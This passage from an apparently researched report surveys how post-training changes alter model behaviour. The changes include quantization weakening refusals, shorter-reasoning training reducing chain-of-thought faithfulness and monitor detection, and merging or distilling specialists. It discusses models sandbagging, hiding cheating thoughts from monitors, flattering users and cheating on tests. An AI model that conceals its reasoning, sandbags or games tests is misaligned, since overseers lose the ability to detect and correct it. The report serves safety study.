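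With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. Its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%, so an operator monitoring perplexity would have seen little sign of the problem. Models varied widely in the precision they needed. Qwen2.5-7B began to lose its refusals at 6 bits, while Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. Even at 8 bits, Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with one format available in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and 7.1% with a more precise format.

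Xu and colleagues attribute some of these failures to the same rounding problem that erased the smallest weight in the example above. In some models, the internal signals behind refusals are small but share a scale with much larger values, so rounding destroys them. Giving smaller groups of values their own scales can restore the refusals. In other models, the refusal signals are already among the large values, so finer scales help little and the operator has to keep the most important layers at 16 bits. Matching the repair to the model recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals without retraining.

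### Repairing safety during quantization

Al Hakim and colleagues protected safety by estimating which weights mattered most to safety and fairness and leaving those at 16 bits. In their main test, they protected 60% of the weights. If the rest take 4 bits, the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, so the model shrinks by 30%, instead of the 75% it would shrink with every weight at 4 bits. Protecting only 20% would lower the average to 6.4 bits, and in a smaller set of tests this also kept harmful responses below the original rate.

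The method sometimes made a model much safer than it was before quantization. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe responses to 15.2% of harmful Korean prompts before quantization, 9.6% after ordinary AWQ, and 66.1% with the protected weights. Al Hakim and colleagues' explanation, that the method preserved safety-critical weights, cannot account for such a large improvement, because keeping some weights at their original values should bring a model closer to its original behaviour.

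*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to repair damage from earlier fine-tuning. It adjusts the scales and rounding limits so that the model's internal activity on harmless prompts stays close to what it was before quantization. The adjustment also pushes activity on harmful prompts away from the region associated with harmless ones, using a boundary learned from the original, safer model.

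They tested it on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 assistant that they had fine-tuned on general instructions, 5% of them harmful. The repair reduced harmful responses from 40.4% to 7.9%, while accuracy on a knowledge test fell by less than a point. The method can repair a model of this size in about 40 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. However, the main results do not show how often the model refuses harmless requests, which the method might increase. The main experiments also stored weights at 8 bits, a milder form of quantization than AWQ or GPTQ, and used models with at most 9 billion weights.

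## Training models to reason more briefly

A reasoning model's chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, which makes responses slower and more expensive. Developers therefore train models to reason more briefly. Shorter reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy, and it could also make a model harder to supervise.

Safety teams use monitors, usually other language models, to read the chain of thought for signs of misconduct. A deliberately poor answer can look just like an honest failure unless the reasoning reveals the intent. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that in almost every setting tested, reading the reasoning was much more effective than looking only at actions and final answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations,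 calls this opportunity "new and fragile" in its subtitle. A reward for shorter reasoning might undermine this monitoring, because it favours leaving text out whether or not a monitor needs it.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues at the University of Sheffield tested this concern by measuring two properties of the reasoning (*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, 2026).

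Faithfulness is how well the reasoning reflects the way a model makes its decisions. Researchers cannot observe those decisions directly, so they measured how much the reasoning helps to predict the model's answers to similar questions. In one task, the model judges whether a patient has diabetes. Other language models then predict its answer for a similar patient, first without seeing its reasoning about the original patient and then with it. If a₀ is their accuracy without the reasoning and a₁ their accuracy with it, then

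faithfulness = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀).

For Olmo3-7B, seeing the reasoning raised prediction accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which removed about 38% of the errors. Even a perfect explanation could not remove them all, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If it gives its most common answer only 60% of the time, nobody can predict its answer more than 60% of the time.

Monitorability is whether a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can detect a particular property of the model's behaviour, in this case whether a cue influenced the answer. The researchers added a cue to a question, such as a claim that most doctors choose a certain wrong option, and compared the model's answers with and without it. They measured monitorability with a score from *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), the paper behind OpenAI's evaluations. The score runs from 0 to 1 and multiplies the monitor's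 detection rate by a measure of how well it avoids false alarms.

The detection rate needs an adjustment because some answers would have matched the cue anyway. Suppose a model picks a certain wrong option 20% of the time without a cue and 50% of the time when a cue points to it. The cue then accounts for at least 30 of every 50 wrong answers that match it, or 60%. A monitor that flags 45% of these matching answers gets a detection rate of 0.45/0.60, or 75%. If its false-alarm measure is 0.9, its final score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

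### Three kinds of length pressure

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B with RL on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems. They compared three methods of shortening the reasoning:

- ThinkPrune cuts off every response at a fixed limit of 3,000 or 4,000 tokens and rewards it only for being correct. A response that already fits gains nothing from being shorter.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt. The reward for a correct answer is 1, and every response loses points in proportion to its distance from the target, whether it is too long or too short.
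- The group length penalty (GLP) compares responses to the same problem. It rewards correct responses for being relatively short and penalises relatively long ones, but never rewards a wrong answer for brevity.

The researchers tested the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. This gave five settings for each base model, or 15 settings from nine trained models. The table shows faithfulness in percent, pooled over seven prediction and decision tasks.

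| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6 | 29.0 | 38.5 |
| GLP | 33.1 | 23.0 | 29.7 |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6 | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.3 |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3 | 26.4 | 20.3 |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by about 70% and nearly halved its faithfulness. But GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and increased its faithfulness, so shorter reasoning is not necessarily less faithful.

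The three methods for shortening reasoning had different side effects. Faithfulness fell in one of three settings with ThinkPrune, two of three with GLP and eight of nine with L1. Part of this difference may come from how much each method shortened the reasoning, since ThinkPrune cut it by only 42% on Qwen3-8B and 29% on Olmo3-7B. Tuning every method to produce the same average length would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of shortening.

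L1 also did more general damage. Olmo3-7B solved 92% of the MATH-500 problems before training and at least 90% after ThinkPrune or GLP, but only 67% to 71% after L1. The L1-trained model did not learn to follow its length targets well either, and used between 1,200 and 1,450 tokens on these problems whichever target it was given. The form of the reward may have contributed, because L1, unlike ThinkPrune and GLP, gives wrong answers credit for their length. If the penalty were 0.0005 points per token, for example, a correct answer 2,000 tokens away from the target would score 0, the same as a wrong answer of exactly the right length.

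### Why faithfulness fell

Most of the loss in faithfulness came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. Across the 15 settings, changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (a rank correlation of 0.87) than with changes in reasoning length (0.46). In eight of the 11 settings where faithfulness fell, lower consistency accounted for more than half of the loss.

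The diabetes task shows how this happens. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still named glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers followed glucose less reliably. Faithfulness on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

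Longer explanations would not fix this kind of loss. With a target of 3,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's reasoning on a general knowledge test was only about 10% shorter than before training, yet its faithfulness was the lowest of the model's five settings. The effect also varied by task. L1 made Qwen3-4B more consistent at predicting whether bank customers would accept an offer, and its faithfulness on that task rose by about 20 points.

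The reasoning itself did become less informative in one situation, when a small change in the question changed the model's answer. Even before training, seeing the reasoning made predictions in these cases 2 to 3 points less accurate. In 10 of the 15 settings, training reduced accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points. These are the cases in which people overseeing a model most need to know what decided its answer.

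### What a monitor could still detect

Monitorability declined less. In one set of tests, the model was told a user's views and then helped the user with a decision, and the monitor had to detect whether the model had adjusted its answer to suit those views. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even when its reasoning was 70% shorter. A model needs only one sentence to mention that a user's politics affected its answer, so it can cut much of its reasoning and still include that sentence.

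The other tests added misleading cues to 150 medical questions. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but with a target of 512 tokens, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62. When Qwen3-8B gave the answer suggested by the cue, the monitor classified its reasoning as ignoring the cue in 40% of cases, compared with 6% before training.

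With a target of 3,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B lost little monitorability. Since the weights were the same for every target, much of the loss at 512 tokens must have come from the target stated in the prompt. A developer could recover that part of the monitorability by raising the target for sensitive questions, without retraining the model. Raising the target would not work for a method such as GLP, which builds the preference for brevity into the weights.

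The loss depended more on how much a model's reasoning had shrunk than on its final length. With the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 on the medical questions, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A minimum length that works for one model may therefore be too short for another.

Monitorability also doesn't measure how often a cue changes the answer, so a model could be misled more often even if a monitor were just as good at spotting the errors. Training did not make the models more inclined to agree with users, but it made some of them easier to mislead on medical questions. The claim about what doctors usually diagnose raised Olmo3-7B's rate of choosing the suggested wrong answer by 39 points after GLP, compared with 25 points before.

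These results come from models with at most 8 billion weights and from tasks that end in a single decision. The researchers could not test long agent tasks with hidden objectives because even 32-billion-weight models failed at them too often in preliminary trials. In earlier work that they cite, Kaufmann and colleagues found that a length penalty reduced monitorability in toy tasks, while MacDermott and colleagues found that penalizing the number of words had no consistent effect.

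Training pressure on the content of a model's reasoning differs from pressure on its length. Earlier research cited by Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating made its reasoning less informative without stopping the cheating. But such damage is not inevitable. OpenAI accidentally graded some models' reasoning during RL and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found that OpenAI's evidence removed most, but not all, of the reviewer's added concern.

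### Longer reasoning is easier to monitor

OpenAI's 2025 study used 13 evaluations in 24 environments and found that monitorability generally improved as models reasoned for longer. This finding comes from comparing different amounts of reasoning when a model is used, so it does not show what a length reward does during training. OpenAI named limits on reasoning length as one way RL could reduce monitorability. In the two large RL runs it examined, monitorability rose early and then changed little.

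The study also found that a small model that reasons for a long time can come close to the ability of a larger model that reasons briefly, and that its reasoning is easier to monitor. But the small model needs more computing power and may be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax." Each model in the comparison was trained only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

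Developers may not need long reasoning for every response. When OpenAI asked models a follow-up question about their behaviour and let the monitor read the additional reasoning, monitorability improved, especially for models that had reasoned briefly at first. A developer could ask follow-up questions only about responses that need a closer look.

### The fall in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that chain-of-thought monitorability had fallen substantially in GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, at most lengths of reasoning. The gap was especially large at medium reasoning effort, because Astra wrote much less reasoning than Sol and more often wrote almost none.

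OpenAI found that most of the overall gap came from shorter reasoning, which often omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. In three environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. It remained in two others, one testing destructive actions and the other testing whether a patient's opinion had influenced a medical answer.

Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But monitors that saw everything, as OpenAI's own monitoring system does, generally did worse with Astra.

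The system card describes a model with less tendency, and less need, to put its reasoning into words, but does not attribute the fall to training for brevity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promotes the model's speed, reporting that computer tasks take about 47% less time than with Sol. That figure measures time per task, not reasoning length, and does not show whether OpenAI rewarded short reasoning.

Greater ability may explain some of the change. The UK AI Security Institute measured the difficulty of mathematics problems that each model could solve half the time without writing any reasoning. Expressed as a length of time, the difficulty was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra's figure may be inflated if its training data included similar problems. It also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's, though generally still understandable.

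OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models better at predicting text after pretraining could solve more problems without written reasoning, as could models with certain changes to their architecture. It also found that RL and training on model-written data could make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI considers both abilities imperfect indicators of monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

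If that is right, a developer could lose monitorability without rewarding brevity, and removing a reward for brevity would not fully restore it. OpenAI could measure how much such a reward contributes to the loss in a large model by training two copies that differ only in that reward and comparing them on the same evaluations.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, noted that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the position paper, which asked developers to report this kind of change. OpenAI did report the fall in its *Safety overview* (2026), listing it among the most important safety facts about the launch. It released the model anyway, citing better results on its alignment evaluations. It said it would not accept further losses beyond a limit, which it did not specify, without new ways to show that a model behaves well in unfamiliar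 situations.

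## What the cases share and how they differ

The table compares the main cases with a broad study of forgetting by Thede and colleagues.

| Case | Change | What moved | Side effect or interaction | How it came to light | Reversed? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rewards | Rewards for clarity and brevity alongside accuracy | Mathematics accuracy | Interaction | Researchers' tests | Partly | Good, but small models |
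| GPT-4o update | Feedback reward and other changes | Flattery | Unclear, probably a side effect | User feedback after launch | Rolled back | Weak, no ablation |
| Goblins | Reward for one personality | Creature words everywhere | Side effect | Users and employees | Not in time for GPT-5.5 | Good measurements, no ablation |
| Safety tax | Refusal training | Reasoning accuracy | Side effect | Researchers' tests | Later methods avoid most of it | Good, but few datasets |
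| Tool-using agents | Helpfulness training after safety training | Safety, slightly | Small side effect | Researchers' tests | Little to reverse | Fair, the later training may have been weak |
| Dolci preference data | DPO | Refusals of harmful requests | Side effect | Researchers' tests | Yes, by filtering | Strong, confirmed by retraining |
| Gnani.AI's model | RL on mathematics, tools and other tasks | Answers in Indic languages | Side effect | Company's tests | Partly, with new losses | Fair, several changes at once |
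| Multilingual fine-tuning | Harmless examples in one language | Compliance with harmful requests | Side effect | Researchers' tests | Milder with gentler training | Good, but small models |
| Claude Code | Lower effort, caching fault, length limit | Coding quality | One interaction in the software, another suspected in the prompt | User complaints | Yes | Fair |
| Extra constraints | Longer prompt | Success at the task | Side effect | Researchers' tests | Ends with the prompt | Fair |
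| Quantization audit | Less precise weights | Refusals | Side effect | Researcher's tests | Milder formats avoid most of it | Mixed, differing software |
| Shorter reasoning | RL with length pressure | Faithfulness, sometimes monitorability | Side effect | Researchers' tests | Partly, with longer targets | Good, but small models |
| GPT-6 Astra | New model | Monitorability | Unknown | Company's tests | No | Clear loss, unclear cause |
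| Legal and medical training | SFT, DPO or both | Robustness across languages, default habits | Side effect | Researchers' tests | Partly, with DPO | Good, up to 80 billion weights |

### Few cases show an interaction

Most of the cases show side effects. Only the joint-reward experiment by Lu and Jiang demonstrates an interaction between training changes, and the size of that interaction is uncertain because the model's starting accuracy was low. The damage grew during training. Between steps 20 and 40, accuracy was 0.47 with all three rewards and 0.51 with the accuracy reward alone. By the end of training, it had fallen to 0.36 with all three rewards and risen to 0.54 with the accuracy reward alone. A developer who compared only short trial runs would have seen less than a quarter of the final gap.

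In Claude Code, a display setting hid the caching fault in most command-line sessions, but that interaction was in ordinary software, not the model's weights. For GPT-4o and Claude Code's prompt, the companies suggested that changes had combined badly but did not publish the comparisons needed to show it.

This is only weak evidence that interactions are rare, because hardly anyone looked for them. Most researchers compared a model before and after a single change, which cannot reveal an interaction. Plaut had all four kinds of model needed to calculate an interaction (trained for safety, helpfulness, both and neither), but used them to measure how well earlier gains lasted.

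### Losses outside the usual tests

In most cases, the damage appeared in something the developer was not measuring or did not treat as important. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for flattery, and the quality score in the quantization audit rose while refusals fell sharply. But Anthropic knew that lower effort would make Claude Code slightly less capable, and OpenAI itself measured Astra's loss of monitorability.

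Thede and colleagues tested how common such hidden losses are. Their framework, CapTrack, uses 28 existing benchmarks to measure what a model can do, what it does by default and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. They trained seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma assistants, with 4 to 80 billion weights, on mixtures of general data and either legal or medical data.

CapTrack reports losses relative to the original score, so a fall from 50 to 40 counts as a 20% loss. The same ten-point fall from 80 would count as 12.5%, which makes models that start with high scores look more stable.

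After legal training, the 80-billion-weight Qwen model lost 16.4% of its robustness across languages, while its knowledge and instruction-following scores held steady. The training had little visible benefit, as the model's score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, changed by less than 1% whether the researchers used SFT, DPO or both. They caution that public benchmarks may not capture everything such training is meant to improve.

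A developer could not have inferred the loss from the other results. Across all the models and training methods, changes in one ability mostly predicted changes in another poorly, with a median absolute correlation of 0.21. Averaging the results does not help either, because some models had large losses in robustness or in long conversations even though their overall average hardly changed.

Some of the measured losses may not be harmful. After legal SFT, the Gemma models attempted tasks with missing information 55% less often. CapTrack counts this as forgetting, but in Plaut's metformin example, the safe response was to ask for the missing dose instead of guessing.

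When Thede and colleagues matched the amount of data, the mix of subjects and the training settings, SFT still caused much more drift than DPO, with an average loss of 12.66% compared with 2.71%. But DPO can harm safety even when the average loss is small. It made the Llama models 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests after legal training, which fits what Goodfire found in the Dolci data.

None of the tested remedies worked everywhere. Replacing the legal mixture with general training data helped some abilities and hurt others, including refusals of unsafe requests. Averaging the weights of the old and new models, or training only a small set of added weights, reduced both the losses and the gains.

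### Answers that change while the average does not

Even a test of the right ability can miss a change if the developer looks only at the average score. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared individual answers before and after training for nearly 30 pairs of models on about 100 sets of questions. They counted answers that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right.

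Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before training. After training, it gets 10 of those 60 wrong but answers 10 others correctly. Its accuracy is still 60%, although 20 answers have changed. The same can happen with refusals, where it could matter a great deal. A model might refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests both before and after an update, yet begin to help with five requests about weapons and begin to refuse five requests for insults.

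Something similar happened when other researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on a small set of reasoning examples. On questions about history, law and other liberal arts, it forgot the answers to 5.4% and learned the answers to 5.3%. The estimated share of answers it truly knew was 78.9% both before and after training.

These figures include a correction for guessing, since a lucky guess can turn into a wrong answer without any loss of knowledge. If a is accuracy before training, a′ is accuracy afterwards and each question has k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate that chance alone turns a share

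(1 − a)(1 − a′) / (k − 1)

of all answers from right to wrong. With four options and 60% accuracy both times, this is 0.4 × 0.4 / 3, or about 5.3%. In the invented example, luck would therefore explain about five of the ten lost answers.

The correction may be too small because it assumes that the questions a model guesses on after training are unrelated to those it guessed on before. A model probably guesses on many of the same questions both times. At 60% accuracy, it would be guessing on about 53 of the 100 questions, getting 13 right by luck and 40 wrong. If it guessed again on those same 53, each would have a 1/4 × 3/4 chance of going from right to wrong. That gives about ten lost answers, so luck could explain every change in the example.

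Under the same pessimistic assumption, the Qwen assistant would still have a real loss of at least 2%. Harmon and colleagues saw the same overall trends when they counted only questions on which two repeated runs agreed. A simple further check would be to run the original model twice and count how many answers change without any training.

Overall, widely used post-training methods caused much less forgetting than earlier research had suggested, and some of the apparent forgetting was a change in answer format. Models trained on code, for example, sometimes put a correct answer inside a program, where the scoring software missed it.

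The two studies disagree on the effects of model size and training method. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models generally forgot less, while Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size. Harmon and colleagues also found no systematic difference between SFT and RL for reasoning. Thede and colleagues found, in a small additional test, that RL caused about as little drift as DPO. Their comparison of training methods is better controlled, because Harmon and colleagues had to compare finished models whose developers had used different data. But Thede and colleagues trained on legal and medical material, so SFT on long reasoning examples may cause less drift than the SFT they tested.

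### Effects that change direction between models

The same change often helped one model and harmed another. Joint rewards lowered accuracy in Qwen2.5 models but mostly raised it in Qwen3. The same harmless examples made small Gemma models comply with more harmful requests but made small Qwen models comply with fewer.

Thede and colleagues saw such reversals even on the kind of task they were training for. Medical SFT raised the 70-billion-weight Llama model's score for classifying health advice by 140% but lowered the 8-billion-weight model's by 34%. After DPO was added, the smaller model scored 35% higher than it had originally. Developers therefore have to test a change again on each new model, even if the data and training method stay the same.

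### Causes, fixes and settings

The number of changes made at once affected what developers could learn about the cause of a problem. OpenAI traced the goblins mainly to one reward, and Goodfire traced weaker refusals to one kind of preference pair, so both could target the cause in their repairs. The GPT-4o update combined several changes. OpenAI could undo the harm by restoring an older version, but this did not show which change was responsible.

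Changes to a prompt are much easier to investigate and reverse than changes to weights. Anthropic could remove the lines of Claude Code's prompt one at a time, and it withdrew the length limit four days after releasing it. By contrast, OpenAI removed the reward behind the goblins too late to help GPT-5.5, which was already in training.

Incidents in commercial products involved large models and real users, but the companies published few controlled comparisons. Academic experiments usually have better controls, but most used models with no more than 8 billion weights, and some used unusually strong training settings. Few studies combine large models with good controls. Goodfire's retraining of a 70-billion-weight model and Thede and colleagues' work come closest, though neither involved the RL with many rewards that commercial developers use.

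### Why uneventful changes are missing

These cases cannot show how often post-training changes cause harm, because companies write post-mortems about regressions and seldom about changes that went well. OpenAI's post-mortem, for example, covers just one of the many updates to GPT-4o. If a company made 200 changes and wrote about only the four that caused harm, every published case would involve harm, even though only 2% of the changes did. Academic research may have a similar bias, since a paper that reports a new kind of interference attracts more attention than one that finds none.

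Harmful changes can also go unreported. OpenAI said the version of GPT-4o it restored had "more balanced responses", but *The New York Times* reported that this version was sycophantic too. Users noticed the goblins because the word is odd in an answer about software. They would be much less likely to notice if a model became slightly more willing to answer harmful requests in Tamil. The published cases could therefore exaggerate how often changes do harm while omitting many of the less visible harms.

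Studies that run a broad set of tests on every model they examine give a better idea of how often these effects occur. Thede and colleagues found an average loss of 2.43% in their main DPO experiments. Harmon and colleagues found that five models given light reasoning training lost between 2.6% and 7.7% of answers but gained more than they lost. Both studies also found much larger losses in particular models and abilities. Neither covers the small adjustments that a commercial developer makes between releases. A company could provide this evidence by publishing the same set of results for every update, including those where little changed.

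## Ways to make a change without disturbing the rest

Most of the repairs described so far came after the damage. A developer can also try to prevent damage by limiting how far training may change the model's behaviour, or by training each skill in a separate copy of the model and merging the copies afterwards. Some safety changes need no training because they can be made in the software around the model.

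### Penalising changes in behaviour

The simplest way to protect a behaviour is to mix examples of it into the new training data. A KL penalty uses such examples differently. It leaves the model free to change on the new task but adds a cost for changing its answers to a second set of prompts, the alignment data. Training then minimises

L_task + λ · KL(new ‖ old),

where L_task is the ordinary training loss, λ sets the price of change, and KL measures how far the model's output probabilities on the alignment data have moved from the original ones.

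Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time. If training lowers this to 94%, the KL term is about 0.001. If training lowers it to 80%, the drop is 15 times as large, but the term is about 140 times as large, at 0.14. The penalty therefore does little to prevent small shifts but strongly limits large ones.

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared this penalty with six other methods. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice, which tends to make a model misbehave on other subjects too. The advice stood in for any behaviour a developer might want in one setting but not in general. To keep the model well behaved elsewhere, the researchers had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

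Mixing these examples into the training data made general behaviour slightly worse. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned the medical task less well. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations of general behaviour and medical performance, though neither removed the trade-off.

In the other experiment, a 2-billion-weight Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors. In some of the training examples, a user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and the assistant confirmed it. The model got better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, even about capital cities and medicine. The alignment data consisted of corrections to wrong claims about capitals. The KL penalty did well again, but the best method was gradient projection, which removes the part of each update that points along the gradient of the alignment data. Results varied widely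 across six training runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

The penalty probably worked better than mixing in part because a model can memorise a few hundred answers while changing everywhere else. The penalty also gets more information from each example, because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. But a commenter on the post asked why the gap was so large, since training on answers written by the original model should act much like the penalty. If the answers came from elsewhere, mixing them in also taught the model an unfamiliar style, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

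The choice of alignment data mattered as much as the method. The model stopped agreeing with wrong answers about common divisors only when the data included examples on that topic. A developer who wants to protect refusals in Tamil should therefore probably include Tamil prompts in the alignment data.

### What ORPO and KL penalties preserved

In *Objective Matters* (January 2026), Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues compared six training objectives on harmless data about mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They held the data and settings fixed and trained a small set of weights added to models with 2 to 9 billion weights. Then they measured the models' skill at the task, resistance to five kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals) and answers to questions about narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic traits.

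One of the six, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), adds a comparison between two answers to ordinary SFT. In the paper's notation the loss is

L_SFT − λ log σ(Δ),

where Δ is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The rejected answers included unsafe ones. DPO also learns from such comparisons but has no SFT term, so it can succeed by making both answers less likely, provided the rejected one falls further. The SFT term in ORPO keeps the preferred answer likely.

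After 800,000 tokens of training on school mathematics, 8.7% of jailbreaks succeeded against the ORPO version of Llama-3.1-8B, and it solved 60.0% of the problems. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts so that the model links the behaviour to being asked for it. With this method, 9.3% of jailbreaks succeeded, but the model solved 73.5% of the problems. ORPO therefore lowered the jailbreak rate by only 0.6 percentage points compared with inoculation prompting, and its accuracy was 13.5 points lower. ORPO had a clearer advantage in its effect on personality. With enough training, SFT and inoculation prompting both made the model endorse the harmful traits more often, while ORPO and the KL penalty caused no measurable change.

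The evidence that the KL penalty protects against jailbreaks is much weaker than the paper's summary suggests. On one well-known attack, vulnerability grew more slowly with the penalty than with SFT. But when models were trained on mathematics, the penalty had the worst average of the six methods across all attacks and amounts of training, with 11.5% of jailbreaks succeeding, compared with 8.5% for SFT and 6.8% for ORPO. On the other three subjects, the average success rate for every method was between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two percentage points.

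This may be because the penalties were applied to different data. Judging by the formula, Vennemeyer and colleagues penalised changes on the task prompts, while Azarbal and colleagues penalised changes on separate alignment data. A model can stay close to its original answers on mathematics problems and still respond differently to a jailbreak.

Developers can also keep the objective and change its inputs. COVER changes the reward weights, and Goodfire filtered preference pairs. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends filtering to harmless examples that make a model more compliant in general.

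### Joining specialists by averaging their weights

Instead of protecting old behaviour during training, a developer can train several copies of one model, each on a different skill, and combine them. The cheapest way is to average their weights. If θ₀ is the shared starting model and φ₁ to φ_K are the specialists, the average is

θ = (θ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_K) / (K + 1).

With six specialists, the result contains only a seventh of each one's change. A variant called task arithmetic adds up the changes φ − θ₀ and multiplies the sum by a chosen factor, so each skill can keep more of its strength.

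In *MOPD* (2026), Ma, Wei and colleagues compared such methods at Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company. They trained specialist models in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering from one 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model. The table shows how much of the specialists' improvement each method retained, averaged over the three skills.

| Method | Improvement retained |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging of weights | 33% |
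| RL on one skill after another | 78% |
| SFT on the specialists' responses | 82% |
| Task arithmetic | 86% |
| RL on all three skills together | 88% |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 94% |

Averaging works less well when the specialists have moved far from their starting point. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) combined six specialists that the video company Kuaishou had trained with large-scale SFT and then RL. Plain averaging retained 24% of their improvement, and the best merging method retained 42%.

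*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a more careful merge. It chooses each layer's weights so that the layer's outputs match every specialist's as closely as possible on that specialist's own answers. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so adding another specialist requires a few hundred of its answers but no retraining.

Merging can weaken safety because it combines everything the specialists have learned, including the side effects of their training. If training on code has made the coding specialist refuse less often, the merged model may inherit part of that change.

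### Distilling specialists into one model

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3.5 Super, avoids copying whole specialists. The student usually starts from the same checkpoint as the specialists and learns from the relevant specialist's token probabilities on the student's own responses. In the simplest version, the training signal for a token is

log p(teacher) − log p(student).

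Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 40%. If the teacher gives it 80%, the signal is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 10%, the signal is −1.39 and training makes it less likely. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas ordinary RL often gives one score for a whole answer.

Sending each prompt to a single specialist teacher limits side effects. A coding specialist that no longer refuses harmful requests does little harm if it supervises only coding prompts. But some prompts belong to two domains, such as a request for code that breaks into a server. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the developer has to decide which teacher is relevant and how to handle conflicts between teachers. A coding specialist that has learned to cheat on tests would also still teach the student to cheat,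 because it supervises the coding prompts.

The student could also learn to imitate the specialists' finished answers through SFT, but this tends to disturb more of its other behaviour. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports a test in which a 1.7-billion-weight student learned agent skills from 8-billion-weight teachers. SFT recovered 99.3% of the teachers' skill and on-policy distillation recovered 73.3%. But scores outside the trained skills fell by 14.8 points with SFT and by 3.3 with distillation.

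Some side effects remain after distillation because the student still has one set of weights. Xiaomi used distillation to build MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights. According to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the model matched or beat its best teacher on most tests, but its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. Its score on a web research test rose from 42.5 to 45.4 but stayed well below the specialist's 51.7. The table for the same model in *MOPD* omits both results.

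One safeguard is to add a frozen copy of the starting model as another teacher, for prompts it already handles well. This works much like a KL penalty on alignment data. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, ordinary multi-teacher distillation retained only 30% of the specialists' improvement. A better recipe that included a frozen copy retained 91%, but only 61% without the copy. A short final stage raised the total to 97% by improving general reasoning, though it lowered scores in two other areas by about a point. Combining the specialists took 585 GPU-hours, not counting their training.

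NVIDIA also used a frozen copy for Nemotron 3.5 Super. But *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that some test scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined, so the developer still has to choose when to stop.

### What parallel teams gain

Ma and colleagues point out that when a company trains skills separately, each team can choose its own rewards, data and settings. If a run fails, only that team has to restart, whereas a restart in joint RL means retraining every skill from the beginning. A safety team could therefore try many versions of a change without delaying the coding team.

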